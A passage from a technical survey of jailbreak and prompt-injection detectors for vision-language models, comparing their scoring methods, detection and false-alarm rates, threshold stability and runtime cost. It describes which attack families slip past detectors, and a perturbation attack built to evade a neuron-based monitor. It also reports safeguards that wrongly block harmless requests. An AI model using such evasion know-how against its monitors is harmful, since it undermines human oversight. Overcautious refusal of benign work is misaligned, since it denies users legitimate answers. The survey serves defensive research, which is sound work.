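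In a simplified example of KCD with k = 2, harmless examples lie on a circle of radius 1 at 0°, 10° and 20°, and harmful ones at 90°, 100° and 110°. An attack at 80° is 1.15 from its second-nearest harmless example and 0.35 from its second-nearest harmful one, so it scores 1.15 − 0.35 = 0.80. An X-ray question at −60° is also 1.15 from its second-nearest harmless example but 1.97 from its second-nearest harmful one, so it scores 1.15 − 1.97 = −0.82.

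### Why the score approximates a likelihood ratio

Both scores approximate Λ, the ratio of an input's probabilities among harmful and harmless inputs. If each group follows a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance gives the logarithm of each probability, up to a constant that depends on the group's spread. The logarithm of the ratio is then

log Λ = ½ (D_harmless² − D_harmful²) + ½ log(|Σ_harmless| / |Σ_harmful|)

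In the example, log Λ is about −36.8 for the X-ray question and 11.2 for the new attack. More harmless data would improve a one-class detector's estimate of D_harmless, but the detector still could not estimate D_harmful.

According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no test with the same false positive rate catches more attacks than a threshold on Λ. MCD only approximates Λ, because it subtracts plain distances rather than squared ones and ignores the term for spread. Hua and colleagues call their score monotonically related to the true ratio. This is not strictly correct, because an input at distances 2 and 1 gets a higher MCD score than one at distances 10 and 9.5, but has a lower ratio if the spreads are equal. KCD is a similar approximation that uses the difference between two distances instead of the difference between their logarithms.

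A more important limit is that the lemma refers to the attacks the detector will face, while RCS estimates their distribution from known attacks. Its score is therefore close to optimal only if new attacks resemble known ones in the projected space.

### Results on a held-out attack family

Hua and colleagues trained RCS on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful examples. The harmful examples were 300 plain requests from AdvBench, 150 role-play jailbreaks and 550 attacks from two families in JailBreakV-28K: text jailbreaks designed for language models and pictures related to the request. The third family, FigStep, appeared only in the test. The 900 harmful test inputs also included images perturbed by VAJM and 550 text prompts from other sources. The 1,000 harmless test inputs were the difficult mixture on which the older detectors had raised many false alarms, and none of its sources appeared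 in the training data.

The table shows means over 20 runs for KCD and MCD, at whichever of three tested layers had the highest AUROC.

| Detector | VLM | AUROC | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | none needed | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with harmful examples | none needed | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.901 | 79.9% | 16.8% |
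| KCD | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA-1.6 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
| KCD | InternVL3 | 0.930 | 97.0% | 21.6% |
| MCD | InternVL3 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

The two JailDAM rows are the clearest evidence that harmful examples help, because both versions use the same CLIP vectors. Hua and colleagues started with an autoencoder trained on harmless examples and added a second one trained on harmful examples. They scored each input by subtracting the second autoencoder's error from the first's. An unfamiliar harmless input should produce a large error in both, so the errors partly cancel out.

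At the thresholds used, however, this version flagged almost as many harmless inputs as the original, so the harmful examples mainly helped it catch more attacks. On LLaVA, MCD likewise caught far more attacks than HiddenDetect, with about as many false alarms. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms by giving up some of the extra detections, but false alarms on 10% to 24% of harmless inputs are still a problem, even when those inputs are difficult.

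Training on harmful examples is also not enough by itself. A logistic classifier trained on FLAVA vectors had an AUROC of only 0.617. The protected VLM's hidden states are probably very helpful but not essential. Hua and colleagues conclude that a detector must use them, but their improved JailDAM reached an AUROC of 0.915 without them.

FigStep accounts for only 150 of the 900 harmful test inputs, and the published results combine all sources. On LLaVA, MCD missed about 25 harmful inputs per run, so it caught at least 83% of the FigStep attacks even if every miss was one of them. The same calculation for KCD gives a minimum of only about 65%. FigStep may also use the same technique as some of the training attacks, whose request-related pictures sometimes contain printed words.

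Retraining with different random seeds hardly changed MCD's AUROC on LLaVA (standard deviation 0.001), but the false positive rate (FPR) varied, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points and a minimum of 2.8%. The detector ranked inputs almost equally well each time, but the threshold changed. Hua and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, since the projection has about a million weights. They also suggest that an operator could require an FPR below 1% and still catch most attacks, because the AUROC is so high. However, LoD detected no attacks on MML at that FPR despite an AUROC of 0.965, so MCD's detection rate there should be measured before anyone relies on it.

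### Multi-turn attacks and learning from a few examples

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker approaches the harmful goal over several messages, each of which seems fairly innocent. Hua and colleagues tested RCS on 100 such attacks from a collection called SafeMTData. When trained without any examples of them, RCS classified only 11.2% correctly. Like the last row of the worked example, these attacks resemble harmless inputs, and the harmful training data contained nothing similar.

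Detection improved greatly with 5 to 10 examples and levelled off somewhere between 5 and 15. Performance on the original test sets did not suffer. In the worked example, using these examples is like adding a harmful group centred on (2, 3) with a standard deviation of 1. The missed attack at (2, 2) is now 1 away from a harmful group, so its score rises from −3.42 to 1.24. The familiar question at (2, 1) still passes, but its score rises from −4.99 to −0.59. Adding examples of attacks that resemble ordinary use can therefore make false alarms more likely.

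Hua and colleagues explain why so few examples might be enough. For the score to be within ε of its ideal value with probability 1 − δ, each harmful group needs about

n ≥ C · (r + 1) / ε² · log(2K / δ)

examples, where K is the number of harmful groups and r is the number of directions in which a group varies. The projection should keep r small. With r = 2, K = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 44C. They did not measure the constant C, but note that values of 0.1 to 0.3 would match the result. The formula therefore makes fast learning plausible but didn't predict it.

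Once an operator has supplied five examples of an attack, that attack is no longer unseen, and RCS is a grade 5 detector for it. RCS is still useful in this case, because a service that discovers a new jailbreak in its records could add a few examples the same day. But the examples and the test attacks came from the same collection, so RCS may partly have learned to recognise the collection's style. Testing it on harmless multi-turn conversations in the same style would show how much it relies on style.

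### SALLIE and its three levels of calibration

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, describe a simpler detector that also covers prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override the instructions an operator has given an application. SALLIE looks up the k most similar training examples at each layer and takes the share that are harmful:

p_l = (harmful examples among the k nearest at layer l) / k

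It then averages p_l over a range of neighbouring layers and flags the input if the average reaches a threshold. Suppose k is 5 and the numbers of harmful neighbours at four layers are 2, 4, 3 and 5. The average is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1.0) / 4 = 0.70, which is above a threshold of 0.65. The method has no learned projection, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed.

SALLIE trains on about 20,000 malicious examples, far more than RCS, and 45,000 harmless ones. Half of the malicious examples are text prompt injections, and 6,000 are image jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K. Most of the test attacks come from other collections, but the text injections in training and test come from the same collection. FigStep may not be new to the detector either, because JailBreakV-28K contains FigStep attacks and Azov and colleagues do not say whether they removed them.

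They tested three levels of calibration, always with separate settings for text and images:

- **Shared:** every VLM uses the same k, compression, relative layer range and threshold.
- **Threshold-only:** each VLM gets its own threshold but keeps the other shared settings.
- **Fully calibrated:** each VLM gets its own value for every setting.

Each tuned threshold was the one that missed the fewest attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. The table gives F1 on the test set.

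| VLM | Input | Shared | Threshold-only | Fully calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 | image | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5 | text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5 | image | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | image | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 | text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma 4 | image | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |

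On Phi-3.5, changing only the threshold nearly doubled the F1 for images. Gemma 4's image F1 also rose from 0.68 to 0.98, although Azov and colleagues had not used that model to choose any of the shared settings. In both cases the score already separated attacks from harmless images well, but the right threshold differed between VLMs. SmolVLM2 did badly at every level, so calibration cannot fix a detector when the hidden states don't separate attacks from harmless inputs.

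With full calibration on Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 646 image attacks but missed 34% of the 913 text attacks. This is surprising, because Li and colleagues had found that harm in a picture leaves a more diffuse signal than harm in a sentence. The image test may be easier because many of the attacks are images of writing, while the harmless images come from sets of questions about pictures. Adding harmless images of writing in the same style, like SelfGuard's control, would help to check this. The gap also depends on the VLM, since on Gemma 3 SALLIE missed 23% of text attacks and 29% of image attacks.

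Even within these averages, results vary widely between sources. On Gemma 3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image injections from one benchmark, VPI-Bench, but none of the 140 from another, Astra. On Phi-3.5, it caught every injection from both.

Azov and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, to judge each input directly. Its overall F1 was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for SALLIE's best fully calibrated result. It raised almost no false alarms but missed a third of the FigStep attacks.

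### Carrying a threshold to new data

Azov and colleagues reran KCD with their own data and the same rule for choosing thresholds. Each threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 0.1%. The table shows the test-set results, with KCD's averaged over three runs.

| Detector | VLM | Harmless text flagged | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCD | Phi-3.5 | 32% | 9% |
| KCD | Gemma 3 | 4% | 34% |
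| SALLIE, fully calibrated | Phi-3.5 | 0.5% | 10.7% |
| SALLIE, fully calibrated | Gemma 3 | 6.0% | 0% |

On Phi-3.5, KCD flagged harmless text 320 times as often as intended. In one run, it flagged 347 of 600 harmless texts. SALLIE did better on text, but its false-alarm rate on images was still about 100 times its target.

The likely cause is the validation data. Of the 14,292 harmless text prompts, 14,042 came from MMLU, a set of exam questions. The harmless test prompts came from three other sources, including one based on hotel reviews. If a detector gives hotel reviews slightly higher scores than exam questions, a threshold set just above the exam questions' scores will flag many of the reviews. For images, the validation set had 1,000 harmless examples from a single source, so a limit of 0.1% allowed only one false alarm, and one unusual picture could move the threshold a long way.

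With the same rule, HiddenDetect made the opposite error, missing every FigStep attack and 91% of the image injections but raising no false alarms on images. Under the calibration rule that Hua and colleagues use, which balances both kinds of error, KCD still flagged 27% of harmless text and 93% of harmless images on Phi-3.5, so the strict target was not the main cause of its false alarms.

KCD's overall F1 on Phi-3.5 was 0.91, compared with SALLIE's 0.87, even though KCD blocked a third of harmless text. F1 understates this problem because it does not count harmless inputs that pass, and because this test set had more attacks than harmless inputs. In ordinary traffic, KCD's false alarms would vastly outnumber its detections.

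The rerun is only an indirect check of the original RCS results, because it used smaller VLMs, added prompt injections that RCS was not designed for, and came from researchers with a competing detector. But in both the rerun and the original experiments, the threshold was less stable than the ranking. A detector that learns from harmful examples still needs its threshold set on harmless inputs from the service itself, and checked again when those inputs change.

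### JailNeurons

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, look for the few numbers in a VLM's hidden states that help a jailbreak succeed. They call these JailNeurons. At each layer, they learn a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron, that turns the layer's output o into (1 − m) ⊙ o, where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Given successful jailbreaks, they look for the mask that minimises

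0.1 · Σ m_j + loss("Sorry")

The loss is small when the VLM begins its answer with "Sorry", and the sum keeps the mask small. The neurons with high mask values, less than 2% of the total, are therefore those whose removal best turns a harmful answer into a refusal. The detector reads these neurons at every third or fifth layer and passes their values to a linear classifier trained on jailbreaks and harmless inputs.

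Switching off the JailNeurons in a single layer of LLaVA-1.5 raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.46. Switching off five times as many random neurons left it at 0.005 or less, so the selected neurons influence whether a jailbreak succeeds.

Gan and colleagues trained one version of the detector on JailBreakV-28K and another on FigStep, with MM-Vet as the harmless data for both. They tested each version on both attack sets and on JAMLLM, an attack that optimises an image's pixels. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of at most 5%.

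| Training attacks | VLM | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailBreakV-28K | Janus-Pro | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| FigStep | LLaVA-1.5 | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| FigStep | Janus-Pro | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

JailBreakV-28K contains FigStep attacks, so the 100% in the first two rows does not measure detection of an unseen attack. Only JAMLLM is new to both versions of the detector. On LLaVA, the detector caught 94% of JAMLLM attacks when trained on varied attacks, but only about half when trained on FigStep alone. This may be because a detector trained on one attack family monitors neurons that are less relevant to another. On LLaVA, 48% of JAMLLM's JailNeurons were also JailNeurons for JailBreakV-28K, but only 12% were for FigStep.

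The JAMLLM figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Gan and colleagues seem to have used the test data to choose the mask value above which a neuron counts. An operator who had never seen JAMLLM could not have chosen it this way. On Janus-Pro they used 0.2, which gave the best result on JAMLLM. At 0.5, the detector would have caught only 45% of the attacks.

On LLaVA, the JailNeurons version trained on JailBreakV-28K and MM-Vet flagged at most 2.2% of harmless inputs from five ordinary data sets, but 17% of XSTest prompts and 39% of those in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that look risky. Selecting neurons greatly reduced false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. On one set of ordinary text prompts, JailNeurons flagged 1.9%, while a classifier that used every neuron in the same layers flagged 44%. The harmless training data mattered just as much, and attack examples did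 not make up for a narrow range of harmless examples. When Gan and colleagues replaced MM-Vet with MM-Bench, which contains only multiple-choice questions, the detector flagged 17% to 35% of inputs from the other four ordinary sets.

Unlike LoD and SelfGuard, this detector was also tested against attacks designed to evade it. Gan and colleagues perturbed images to make the VLM give a harmful answer while keeping the JailNeurons' values close to those for the original image. The detector still caught 90.3% of these attacks. An attacker who targeted the classifier's decision boundary directly might do better, since the values would only need to cross the boundary rather than stay close to the original image's values.

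### Why harmful examples helped JailDAM but not LoD

Harmful examples clearly helped JailDAM, but Liang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding plainly harmful requests to the training data for LoD's autoencoder. These results are compatible because the two detectors started with different information and were given different examples.

LoD's layer classifiers have already been trained on plainly harmful requests, so training the autoencoder on more of them adds little. JailDAM, by contrast, had only a list of concepts from a written policy and had not been trained on harmful requests of any kind.

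In the RCS training set, 700 of the 1,000 harmful examples were jailbreaks, whereas the plain requests added to LoD contained no information about disguises. This may be why the plain requests improved LoD's results on some attacks and worsened them on others.

The two groups also used the harmful examples differently. Liang and colleagues penalised a single autoencoder for reconstructing harmful inputs too well, but it still doesn't measure how closely a new input resembles known harmful ones. The improved JailDAM has a second autoencoder that does. The tests may also have widened the difference, because LoD already averaged 0.97 to 0.98 with harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 and had little room to improve, whereas JailDAM was tested on unfamiliar harmless inputs, where a comparison with harmful ones should help most.

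None of these experiments shows how much of RCS's advantage depends on having seen real jailbreaks. Hua and colleagues could test this by retraining RCS with only the 300 plain requests from AdvBench and comparing the result with a version trained on 300 jailbreaks. If the two did about equally well, an operator could get most of the benefit from a grade 3 detector without collecting any attacks.

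## What detection costs to run

An operator has to run a detector on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. The cost per prompt depends mainly on the kind of computing the detector needs:

- JailGuard has the VLM write eight answers.
- MirrorCheck has the VLM describe the image, then runs an image generator.
- CIDER runs a diffusion model for 350 denoising steps.
- GradSafe runs the prompt forwards through the VLM, then works backwards to compute gradients.
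- JailDAM and SelfGuard run CLIP, a separate and much smaller model.
- HiddenDetect, LoD, RCS, SALLIE and JailNeurons read hidden states from one forward pass, a single run of the prompt through the VLM's layers.

The VLM has to run that forward pass anyway before it can answer. Generating the answer usually takes much longer, because it requires another pass for every token.

### Seconds per input

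Liang and colleagues timed LoD and the five untrained detectors on three VLMs. They used one A800 data-centre GPU, except for GradSafe on Qwen2.5-VL, which needed four because it used so much memory. The table shows the average seconds per input.

| Detector | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 15.22 | 21.24 | 16.39 |
| MirrorCheck | 1.99 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| CIDER | 0.91 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
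| GradSafe | 0.85 | 0.87 (four GPUs) | 1.08 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| LoD | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

On LLaVA, JailGuard took about 60 times as long as LoD. It was still slow with a faster model. Azov and colleagues measured a median of 12.9 seconds when they ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. An operator could shorten the wait by generating JailGuard's eight answers in parallel, but would still have to pay for all of them.

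GradSafe's time on Qwen2.5-VL looks close to LoD's, but four GPUs for 0.87 seconds amount to 3.5 GPU-seconds, more than five times LoD's 0.62.

The difference in speed between LoD and HiddenDetect on LLaVA is harder to explain, because both need only one forward pass. HiddenDetect also multiplies hidden states by the unembedding matrix at 14 layers, but this takes less arithmetic than processing one extra token, so the software is a more likely cause. Azov and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on the same VLM and measured about 0.42 seconds for inputs with images and 0.08 seconds for text. Better code may therefore eliminate differences of a few tenths of a second between these detectors.

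### Time added to a model that is already running

Liang and colleagues report total times. Nearly all of LoD's 0.25 seconds must be the forward pass, because its classifiers need only about 131,000 multiplications and its autoencoder is tiny. If the VLM is already processing the prompt, LoD should add almost no time.

Hua and colleagues timed KCD and MCD on a machine with two RTX 4090 GPUs. LLaVA's forward pass took 0.638 seconds, to which KCD added 0.026 seconds (4.0%) and MCD added 0.036 seconds (5.5%). Both needed less than 0.015 GB of extra memory. Most of the added time went on the projection, which took 0.022 seconds in KCD and 0.028 seconds in MCD, although both use the same network for it. That 0.006-second gap is more than half of the difference between KCD and MCD, and it may be measurement noise.

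Including the forward pass, MCD's total time is 0.67 seconds, almost three times LoD's on the same VLM. This gap doesn't show that MCD's detection step is slower, because the two groups used different GPUs and inputs, and the forward pass accounts for nearly all of both totals.

SALLIE can add much more time. Azov and colleagues ran the forward passes on four L4 GPUs and the search for similar training examples on a CPU. The table shows seconds per input.

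| VLM | Forward pass, 1,000 tokens | Added by search, text | Added by search, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 1.024 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.292 | 0.420 | 1.743 |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.216 | 0.044 | 0.322 |

For images on Phi-3.5, SALLIE's search for similar examples took six times as long as the forward pass. These timings leave out the vision encoder and the transfer of data between GPU and CPU, so the real total is higher. KCD's search took only 0.004 seconds, but it covered 2,000 examples of 256 numbers each, whereas SALLIE's covered about 65,000 examples with up to 3,072 numbers at each layer.

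Compression removes most of this search time and storage. When Azov and colleagues reduced Gemma 3's hidden states to 64 numbers for images, the search took less than 0.05 seconds and the stored examples shrank from 10.4 GB to about 0.3 GB. Validation accuracy was almost the same.

### Reading hidden states in a live service

Researchers usually time detectors on one prompt at a time, but services use engines such as vLLM, which process many users' requests together. Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent* that the usual ways of extending these engines give access to the final scores for the next token but not to hidden states. Khatri's software adds this access, and must match hidden states to users at every step. It supports only one minor version of vLLM and, by default, does not run when the engine splits a model across several workers. If a detector makes vLLM wait for its decision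 on one request, every other request in the batch waits too.

Copying the hidden states also takes time. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a tool that slowed processing by 0.4% to 6.8% for offline batches and by about 6% for a moderately busy online service. A detector that reads only the last token should slow processing less, provided the engine discards the other tokens' hidden states immediately. The last token's hidden states take up about 0.25 MB in a VLM with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, by Liang and colleagues' formula. Keeping them for every token of a 3,000-token prompt would take about 0.8 GB.

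*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector slowed a complete system. The detector, ICP, is a small classifier that scores every token read or written by Beam, a large language model from the company Reflection AI. Beam ran on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users, and the service held back each new token until ICP had scored it. Running ICP on one of those GPUs reduced output by 4.8%, measured in tokens per second, and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When ICP had a fifth GPU to itself, total output fell by 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20%.

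LoD and RCS score each prompt once, so they should slow a service less than ICP does. They could still delay the first token, because the service has to wait for the result before it answers.

### Refitting the detector and setting thresholds

A detector that reads hidden states has to be fitted again for each new VLM. For LoD, Liang and colleagues report 12 seconds to train the layer classifiers and 2 seconds to train the autoencoder. These times cannot include collecting the hidden states, because the classifiers alone use 400 training and validation inputs, which would take 100 seconds at LLaVA's speed of 0.25 seconds each. With the autoencoder's data and the inputs used to set the threshold, the total is about 900 inputs, which would take four to nine minutes, depending on the VLM.

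Processing SALLIE's 65,000 examples would take very little computing time, three to five hours on Gemma 3 or Phi-3.5 if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. JailDAM and SelfGuard avoid this step when the operator changes the VLM because they use CLIP's vectors, which stay the same.

Operators also need to set and check thresholds. With SALLIE's other settings unchanged, the best threshold for images was 0.90 on Gemma 3, 0.68 on Phi-3.5 and 0.61 on Gemma 4. On Gemma 3, the threshold for text was 0.61, so a single value would not suit both images and text even on one model.

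Alfano and colleagues calculate that a detector that raised no false alarms in 3,217 harmless sessions could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%. An operator who wants to confirm a rate below 0.1% therefore needs several thousand harmless inputs for each model and input type. Collecting representative inputs will probably take far more effort than fitting the detector.

### What early blocking saves

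Hua and colleagues point out that a detector can save computing time by stopping an attack before the VLM writes an answer. In ordinary traffic this saving is small. In the earlier example of a million prompts, LoD caught 487 of 1,000 attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. If each answer takes two seconds to generate, stopping those attacks saves about 16 minutes. A detector that adds 0.026 seconds to every prompt, as KCD does, adds more than seven hours across the million prompts. If it stopped the same number of attacks, it would save time overall only when each stopped answer would have taken more than about 53 seconds.

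The 9,990 false alarms would save another five and a half hours, but only by denying users answers they should have received. Early blocking saves more when answers are very long or when attackers flood a service with prompts. A better reason to block early is that it keeps harmful text from being generated.

### Who can use which detector

| Detector | Model's owner | Company hosting open weights | Customer of a closed interface |
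|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | yes | yes | yes, but pays for eight extra answers |
| MirrorCheck | yes | yes | yes, with an extra description and an image generator |
| CIDER, JailDAM, SelfGuard | yes | yes | yes, on separate hardware |
| HiddenDetect, LoD, RCS, SALLIE, JailNeurons | yes | yes, with changes to the serving software | no |
| GradSafe | yes, with software that computes gradients | yes, with software that computes gradients | no |

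A model's owner and a company hosting its open weights can choose from much the same detectors, but the owner can also fit the detector before release. The hosting company has to refit the detector whenever it adopts a new version of the model.

Of the detectors that did best in the comparisons on Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, customers of a closed interface can use only SelfGuard. Azov and colleagues suggest placing an open-weight model in front of the closed model and reading the open model's hidden states, though they did not test this. Customers would then pay for the open model's whole forward pass as well as the detector's small amount of extra computation. The open model might also fail to decode a disguised request that the closed model can decode.

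### Figures from safeguards in production

There are no published figures from live traffic for any of the VLM jailbreak detectors discussed so far. The best available comparison is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 user conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

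*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses less compute. A linear classifier reads the protected model's hidden states throughout each exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model for a second check. During a month of live traffic, the classifier sent on about 5.5% of exchanges. The system ran in shadow mode, so it recorded its decisions without acting on them. The table compares it with three earlier designs.

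| System | Added computing cost, first row = 100 | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Hidden-state classifier, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is very large, but the effect on refusals depends on the comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first version. However, their own test of a similar design to the first version gave 0.073%, and two of the systems that used more computation refused fewer queries than the final one.

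A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, including any real attacks. At a false positive rate of 1%, LoD would wrongly flag about 10,000. The comparison is unfair to LoD because the Anthropic system covers a narrow range of subjects that few users ask about, while LoD tries to detect every kind of harm. Cunningham and colleagues also trained their classifiers on synthetic examples of the harm they wanted to stop, and their system can use the model's answer as well as the prompt.

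If LoD were the first stage of a similar system and flagged 10% of harmless prompts, the second stage would cost about twice as much to run as in Anthropic's test, assuming the same second-stage model.

Google has also deployed classifiers that use Gemini's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that these classifiers cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as checking each prompt with a language model. When they sent only uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. They trained the classifiers on examples of attacks, and say their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the detector.

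Safeguards that need little computation can still raise false alarms in production. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it said it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes react to harmless requests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in Anthropic's testing an August update cut the number of biology queries that the system passed to a less capable model by about 85%. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but still expects its classifiers to block some harmless uses. These are relative improvements, so they cannot be compared directly with the false positive rates of LoD or RCS.
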